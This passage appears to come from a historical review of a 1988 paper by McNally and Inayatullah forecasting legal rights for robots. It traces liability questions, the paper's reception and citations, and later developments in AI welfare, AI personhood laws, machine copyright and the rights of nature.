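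They also quote a report that Swedish employers paid the same taxes for robots as for human employees, and that some Japanese companies paid union dues for them. The companies made these payments, though supporters might say that the robots were paying out of their own labour and had earned rights by it. A tax on a machine doesn't ordinarily give the machine a claim to anything.

McNally and Inayatullah give the example of a fatal accident at a Michigan company, where a machinist entered a robot's working area and its arm pinned him against a safety pole. Better sensors and programming might have prevented his death. They expect harder cases once robots program themselves in response to their surroundings, because a robot might then commit a crime that no human had planned. Lawmakers could require something like Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure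 a human being, and add an instruction to shut down if a conflict arises. McNally and Inayatullah recognize that this would fail if a robot had to choose between one person and many, or if shutting down would hurt someone.

A fine would be useless against a robot that owns nothing. McNally and Inayatullah suggest giving the robot to the injured party to use, reprogramming it or destroying it. They would not be surprised to see right-to-life groups for robots in the 21st century. The owner also loses something under each of these penalties, so they could work as penalties on the owner. Whether they also punish the robot depends on whether it can lose anything that matters to it, and the paper's discussion of intent does not settle that.

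### Computers as judges

McNally and Inayatullah thought that computers might run the courts within fifty years. Judges would first use them to find precedents. A "legal reasoning robot" would then advise on the law, which they hoped would speed up procedure and reduce appeals. Eventually attorneys would enter the facts, a human judge would supervise the preliminary stages, and a computer would decide the case. Human judges might be needed only for appeals.

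Because only about 5 percent of cases reached trial, McNally and Inayatullah also expected programs to help people settle. A program would take each side's account, show both sides similar cases and estimate what would happen at trial. People might trust it partly because of the "magic" and authority of the machine. They acknowledged that law is full of assumptions and biases, and that computers would at first shift power from judges to programmers.

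In a note, they describe how such a program might work, following a 1977 article by Anthony D'Amato. The program would code a win for the plaintiff as +1 and a win for the defendant as −1, and treat the facts of past cases as the variables that explain the result. It would then use multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each variable contributes, to estimate which outcome a new case is closer to.

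The first case for a robot's rights would be hard to win in a court of this kind, because the program extends the pattern of earlier rulings. If judges had always treated robots as property, there would be no ruling in a robot's favor to extend. McNally and Inayatullah expect later computers to devise novel solutions, which might overcome this problem. Even so, a computer could decide cases without having any rights itself.

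### Capitalism and crisis

Near the end of the article, McNally and Inayatullah describe a chart for generating scenarios. One axis runs from flesh, consciousness and soul, through people with artificial limbs and robots that can learn, to a mechanical gadget that executes human programs. The other runs from no rights, through robots with guardians and robots that represent themselves, to full human rights. Further dimensions could separate moving robots from stationary ones, or household robots from military ones. Rivers and companies have no obvious place between flesh and machine, although both can hold rights. The chart also doesn't show what would move a robot from one position to another.

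McNally and his co-author give their explanation much earlier in the paper, in its history of rights. They say robots will gain rights "only insofar as" this strengthens the capitalist system, most likely in a crisis when anarchy and legal unpredictability threaten that system. AI and robotics might cause the crisis. They call the link to capitalism unfortunate and give no example of an earlier crisis that had this effect.

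Some later proposals do fit. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, notes that people typically defend legal personality for AI on practical grounds, by comparison with corporations. Harris describes a 1994 proposal by the lawyer Curtis Karnow for "electronic personalities", which would allow new forms of economic interaction and shield individuals from some kinds of liability. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes an argument similar to the crisis claim. It argues that humans must offer AI legal personhood to stabilize the system, including inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs. However, the danger it describes is conflict with a superintelligent AI, not disorder in markets.

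These proposals show what reasons writers find persuasive rather than why governments act. Businesses also have strong reasons to oppose robot rights. McNally and Inayatullah themselves say that companies buy robots because they are productive, cheap to maintain and never strike. Giving robots an income and time off would remove much of that advantage. Commerce also does not need robots to have rights. Pagallo (2011) quotes the view that an autonomous agent, like a Roman slave, can make transactions that bind its master and so make markets more efficient. If capitalism did lead to rights for robots, they would more plausibly be rights to own property and make contracts than rights to friendship and caring.

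The rights of nature also cast doubt on the word "only". Stone cites an 1886 Pennsylvania decision that let a coal company keep polluting a river because personal inconvenience had to yield to "a great public industry". McNally and Inayatullah's theory would predict that result, but the later decisions in favour of rivers are much harder to explain as help for capitalism. Explaining them as a way to calm protest and so protect the system would let the theory fit any result, and it would then predict very little.

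The claim also fits badly with their hope that robot rights will bring a new respect for humans, machines and nature together. If a government granted the rights in order to rescue markets, the exploitation of all three could continue. They also urge judges and legislators to plan before a crisis, while expecting that it will take a crisis to produce the rights. They don't say so, but the two are compatible if early planning only prepares the options that a government later adopts in a hurry.

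### Whether liability problems call for rights

The legal unpredictability they feared is mostly uncertainty about who pays for harm. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that this uncertainty is a reason for legal personhood. Ordinary liability depends on a person's intention or negligence, or a fault in an organization, and there may be none of these when a credit-scoring system refuses a loan because of a pattern its developers cannot explain. On this view, always blaming developers, operators or owners does not solve this problem.

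But strict liability does not require fault. The law already makes a wolf's keeper pay for the harm the animal does, and it could do the same to a robot's owner or maker, with insurance to spread the cost. McNally and Inayatullah themselves wonder about no-fault computer insurance. Courts have also adjusted human duties to take account of machines. Freitas reports a 1981 case in which a court inferred a pilot's negligence partly from the pilot's switch from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. Freitas saw the case as a precedent in favour of robots, but it gave the autopilot no rights.

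Personhood could leave victims worse off. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports critics' warning that an AI "person" would shield the humans who build and deploy it from liability. McNally and Inayatullah had already imagined such a defense in 1988, with a manufacturer pleading that its robot was alive.

The case for legal personhood is strongest when an AI has no identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine people coming to trust a particular AI to settle certain disputes and continuing to use it after its owner has gone. If the AI then caused harm, making it a legal person might help a court manage the risk. Victims would be compensated only if the AI had assets that a court could take. The court presumably could not take the inalienable property described in *Against Coercion*.

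Even then the AI would need only duties. A thing fails all three of Stone's tests if others can sue it but it cannot sue for its own injuries or benefit from a judgment. Stone mentions a ship that pirates had seized and used without its owners' knowledge. The United States condemned and sold it, and in 1844 the Supreme Court refused to release it to the owners, reasoning that the case was against the ship for the ship's own offence. A court could seize and sell an ownerless robot on similar grounds to compensate the people the robot had harmed, without giving it any rights.

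## How the paper was received and how its forecast stands

McNally and Inayatullah expected disbelief because they had already met it. People in government questioned the credibility of an agency that paid for research on robot rights. Many futurists also disliked the subject, especially those who worked on environmental or humanistic futures. They assumed that the two planners had overlooked the jobs robots would destroy, the help they would give world capitalism, and the way robotics encourages people to think of the brain as a kind of computer. The assumption was unfair, since the article touches on all three.

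### Ridicule and motive

In his 1998 essay, Inayatullah called the article the most ridiculed thing he had written. Pakistani colleagues mocked him for worrying about robots when they themselves lacked human rights, economic rights and rights to their own language. The futurist Hazel Henderson said she would happily join an internet discussion group as long as nobody discussed the rights of robots.

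The Pakistani colleagues' objection is serious, and scholars still make it. Birhane and van Dijk argued in 2020 that the robot rights debate concentrates on "first world problems" and neglects urgent ones, according to Sentience Institute's *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities Appendix*. Inayatullah suggested that people resist robot rights partly because they think giving a right to a robot takes one from somebody else. He saw the denial of robot rights as an example of how societies exclude people, animals and whole civilizations. That answers the charge that the subject is trivial, but he gave no evidence that thinking about robots makes anyone treat people better.

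He also wrote that he and McNally had wanted, even more than to forecast rights for robots, to show that rights are legal conventions and not facts of nature. But Harris concludes from the 1988 introduction that they were also concerned for the robots themselves, which might come to have emotions and to suffer. The passage Harris relies on is weak evidence for this. In it, the two men list what present robots lack, including suffering and fear, and predict that future robots will have many of these characteristics, but they don't say that anyone should spare robots pain.

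A later passage supports Harris better. McNally and Inayatullah describe a short play by Don Mitchell about robots on an assembly line and remark that these robots, unlike exploited workers, "have no way to voice their suffering". Both sympathy for machines and a wish to make a point about human conventions may have motivated them. The 1998 account is one author's recollection after ten years of mockery, and the point about conventions is easier to defend to sceptical colleagues than the sympathy.

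The 1998 essay predicts legal rights for robots more firmly than the 1988 article does ("they will, to be sure!"), but it gives no date. Such rights obviously fit only one of its four scenarios, a society in which people, animals, plants and technology can all communicate as legitimate partners. In another, the difference between human and machine disappears, and so does the idea of rights. The other two are business as usual and a collapse in which the physically strongest have the rights. Inayatullah wrote two more essays on the subject in 2001. According to Harris, one updates the 1988 argument with newer references, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions about AI, and the other covers much the same material as the 1998 essay.

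### Who cited the article

Two of the early citations came from people with links to Inayatullah. Dator, the futurist whom the Judiciary had retained, cited the article in a 1990 review of recent work on the future, in a discussion of artificial life and AI rights. Sudia (2001) used it in a "jurisprudence of artilects", or artificial intellects, which included a blueprint for a synthetic citizen. The article was one of only four references, and Sudia credited another claim to a personal communication from Inayatullah. Kim (2005) cited it in a study of artificial life and rights in *The Sims*, a video game in which players direct the lives of simulated people.

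In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh cited the 1988 article in work on robot rights. He proposed that people give moral consideration to things within social relations, instead of first establishing what a thing is like inside. This resembles the argument from convention, but Coeckelbergh reached it by criticizing the standard ethical theories, and the citation alone doesn't show that he took the idea from the article.

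Nothing suggests that Hawaii's judges ever debated robot rights among themselves, although some accounts say the state's judiciary "debated" the subject. The record shows only the researchers' early meetings with administrators and attorneys, and an article that did not represent the courts' views.

For *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), Harris and Anthis searched four scientific databases and Google Scholar for phrases such as "robot rights" and "moral patient". They screened 2,692 results, including duplicates, and kept 294 items, of which the 1988 article was the oldest. The searches missed two earlier articles, Freitas's of 1985 and Lehman-Wilzig's of 1981, which appear in the review because later items cite them. Harris and Anthis also excluded works that mentioned the subject only briefly, as Putnam had.

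For the history published in 2022, Harris started from those 294 items and followed their reference lists and the later works that cited them. Harris also searched the full texts of 270 of the items for particular names. "Inayatullah" appeared in 11, not counting his own work, compared with 27 for "Solum", 13 for "Freitas" and 7 for "Lehman-Wilzig". These figures are rough because Harris did not check each result by hand, and an item counted even if the name appeared in only one footnote.

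On Google Scholar in 2021, the 1988 article had 82 citations, Lehman-Wilzig's had 78, and Solum's 1992 article had 628. Solum's article had nearly eight times as many citations overall as McNally and Inayatullah's, but appeared in only about two and a half times as many of the texts that Harris searched. Much of its lead must come from other kinds of work, and Harris notes that many of the citing authors were writing about intellectual property and liability.

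### Why Solum's article did better

Solum asked whether an AI could become a legal person in two imaginary cases. In one, an AI applies to serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. In the other, an AI claims the constitutional rights of a person for its own sake. Like McNally and Inayatullah, Solum took inspiration from Stone, but he did not cite them, Lehman-Wilzig, Willick or Freitas.

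Harris suggests that professional standing explains part of the difference. Solum was a law professor writing in a law review, while none of the earlier authors held a post in legal academia or published in a mainstream law review. Harris doubts that "legal personhood" sounded more pressing than "rights of robots", because Solum's introduction is openly hypothetical too. Solum may also have benefited from answering objections in detail and from connecting AI to both general questions about personhood and everyday questions about liability.

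The best evidence for the last suggestion comes from Karnow, the lawyer who proposed "electronic personalities" in 1994. His 1996 article on liability has nearly three times as many citations as the one on personhood. He wrote both within two years, so reputation and timing can hardly explain the difference. Lawyers seem to cite work that helps with disputes they already have. McNally and Inayatullah did discuss liability, but they took their categories from Lehman-Wilzig, so a lawyer who wanted those categories had little reason to cite their paper instead of his.

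### A window that closes in 2038

The forecast covers 2013 to 2038, so it has not failed yet. Because McNally and Inayatullah called robot rights a "strong possibility", even the absence of such rights in 2038 would not strictly refute them. In the shorter term, they expected computers made of living material in the early 1990s and thought a "science court" for technical disputes might emerge within ten years, but neither happened.

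Later forecasts have placed rights for robots about as far in the future as the 1988 paper did. Harris and Anthis mention a 2006 paper for the British government which argued that robots could be granted rights within 50 years. *Legal Rights for Robots by 2060?* (2017) used Inayatullah's method, causal layered analysis, and judged some form of legal rights likely, partly because machine intelligence might grow beyond human control or prediction by 2060. The latest date forecast was 50 years away in both 1988 and 2006, and 43 years away in 2017.

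Kurzweil's 1999 predictions have fit events better so far. He expected that machine rights would not be a mainstream debate by 2019, that discussion of them would be growing by 2029 but the law would not fully recognize them, and that the basic rights would be settled by 2099.

### How far along Milner's stages

Milner's seven stages, from a changed image to government action, measure progress more finely than asking whether robots have rights yet. In the first stage, robots must come to look like rational actors. Chatbots now reason and converse well enough to meet much of that condition, but seeming rational may not be enough to persuade people that an AI deserves rights. In a 2018 experiment that Sentience Institute summarizes, Akechi and colleagues asked 78 people about different kinds of beings. The participants saw robots as having more agency than dogs or human infants but about as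 little capacity for experience as rocks, and moral consideration rose with perceived capacity for experience.

Surveys from before the current chatbots suggest that people support some rights for machines but not others. In 2020, Lima and colleagues asked online participants about 11 possible rights for future autonomous systems. The participants opposed most of them but supported protection against cruel treatment and punishment, a right that McNally and Inayatullah had also listed.

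The second stage, in which people work out a justification, is well under way. Harris and Anthis found that scholars writing on the subject broadly agree that people may one day owe moral consideration to some machines or programs, although those who dismiss the question are unlikely to write papers about it. Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have morally significant interests in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it. They study AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests and what people would owe them if they did.

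Other writers justify rights for AI without relying on an inner life. Su and Teo (2026), in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, separate the question from sentience and consciousness, and present rights as a way to counter the concentration of corporate power over AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that very capable systems must have basic private law rights before further regulation of them can work. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues, contrary to Su and Teo, that robot personhood would help the rich gain privileges and escape accountability, as the legal personhood of companies already has. Which side is right about corporate power depends largely on who would enforce the AI's rights. *Jacobin* has the better argument if the company that owns the AI also chooses its guardian.

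Companies have begun to change how they treat their systems, a change that belongs to Milner's third stage. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let some models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised to preserve the weights of the models it had publicly released. McNally and Inayatullah had imagined robots demanding protection from losing their power supply. A model whose weights are in storage is not running, but the company could run it again.

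None of these measures gives a model a legal right. Anthropic adopted them voluntarily while saying it was uncertain about its models' moral status, and it can withdraw them. Under Stone's tests, the model or a guardian would have to be able to sue if the company broke its promise, and neither can.

The support groups that McNally and Inayatullah predicted for the fourth stage also exist. Enthusiasts founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots in 1999, and People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners existed by 2015. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, names the AI Rights Institute, the United Foundation for AI Rights and the Sentience Institute among those pushing for ideas like AI personhood. Harris and Anthis both worked for the Sentience Institute, and Harris's history ends by suggesting ways to increase interest in AI rights. Because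 the field's main historian is also one of its promoters, the interpretations call for more caution than the counts.

### What governments have done

Milner's last three stages concern lawyers and government, and little of that part of the forecast has come true. No jurisdiction has given an AI system rights that it or a guardian can enforce in court. Several official gestures resemble grants of rights but were more publicity than law, since none led to a robot bringing a claim. The Japanese city of Nanto entered Paro, a care robot shaped like a seal, in a household registry in 2010. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, and Tokyo granted residence to a chatbot.

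The European Parliament went further in 2017, suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". It retreated in 2020, proposing that new liability rules begin by stating that AI systems have no legal personality. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2026) finds that current regulation still treats AI as something manufactured, and proposes a new status of "legal agency" for the most advanced systems. The law has thus mostly stayed with product liability, the first of the six categories that McNally and Inayatullah considered.

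Argentina may go further. In June 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to give legal status to companies run entirely by AI, as Pollio reported in *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (2026). ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI itself and reports experts' warnings that it would let wrongdoers escape responsibility.

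Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, gives a narrower account, in which the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. On that account the company would hold the rights, as companies already do, and a person would answer for its debts. A Senate committee resumed work on the bill in August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026), but the bill had not become law by late September. If it passes, it will support the 1988 claim that commercial need drives such changes, but not the hope that people will come to respect machines for their own sake.

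Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognizing AI personhood in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, another right on the 1988 list. McNally and Inayatullah imagined a "bold lawyer" opening a new future by arguing that a robot is a person, but in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah that lawyer would first need the legislature to change the law.

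The bans do show that legislators now take the idea seriously enough to legislate against it. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, criticizes AI personhood because American law reserved such rights for human beings, but thinks present trends point towards its eventual recognition in some form. An opponent has little reason to exaggerate the other side's chances, except to alarm allies.

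### Copyright for machines

McNally and Inayatullah also expected computers to design their own software soon, and asked who would own it. They quoted a 1985 conference paper by Robert Anderson, who thought the law might need to change to protect programs with non-human authors. Anderson's reason was that copyright lasted for the author's lifetime, which makes no sense for a computer. (Under the 1976 Copyright Act it actually lasted for the author's life plus fifty years.)

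Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the question by naming his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The US Copyright Office refused to register it, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Like Anderson, the judges noticed the link between copyright and the author's lifetime, but they took it as a sign that Congress meant authors to be human. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Thaler had wanted the copyright for himself, so the AI system would have gained no rights if he had won.

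Britain changed its law the year the article appeared. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works, but under it the author is the person who made the arrangements for creating them. Anderson was right that such works could need special rules, and Britain wrote those rules without giving the computer any rights.

### Rights for nature

The article's forecast was more accurate about the rights of nature. In 2008 Ecuador put these rights into its constitution, as McNally and Inayatullah had suggested the United States do, and anyone may go to court to enforce them. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court relied on them to stop mining in the Los Cedros forest. That case meets all three of Stone's tests, since people can sue on the forest's behalf, the court considered harm to the forest, and the forest benefited from the ruling.

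Other attempts have failed. An Indian court declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons in 2017, but the country's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie a bill of rights in 2019, and a federal judge struck it down the next year.

McNally and Inayatullah wrote that an understanding of the legal side of human creations such as robots could emerge once people respected the right of all things to exist. Nature did gain rights first, in Ecuador and then with New Zealand's Whanganui River, but neither country has since given rights to machines. Idaho and Utah also linked nature with AI, but each did so in a law that denies personhood to both.
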